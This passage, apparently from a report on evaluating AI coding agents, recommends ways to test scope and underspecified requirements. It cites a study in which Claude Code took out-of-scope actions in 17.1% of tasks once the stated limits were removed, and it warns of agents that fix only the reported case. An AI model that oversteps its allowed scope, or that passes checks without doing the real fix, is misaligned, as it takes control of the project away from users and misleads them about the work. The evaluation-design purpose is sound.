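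The evaluator can also check whether each change in the finished work traces to a request or to evidence in the project, and report separately the changes that don't. The evaluator should decide beforehand whether comments and documents count, since that was the only point of disagreement in Lim and Neo's check. The final tests should include other cases of the same rule to find agents that repair only the reported case.

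When Qu and colleagues removed the statement of what the agent was allowed to do from otherwise identical tasks, Claude Code's rate of out-of-scope actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. With the statement in place, the agent only had to follow a list. A test that spells out the limits can therefore make an agent look more restrained than it will be with a user who hasn't thought to mention them.

Finally, the tests should include some missing requirements that the agent can't work out from the project. The agent can learn from the shop's logs that a retry needs to check for an earlier charge, but not how many times the owner wants to try a customer's card before giving up. In that case, the agent should ask, or choose a number that is easy to change and tell the owner what it chose.
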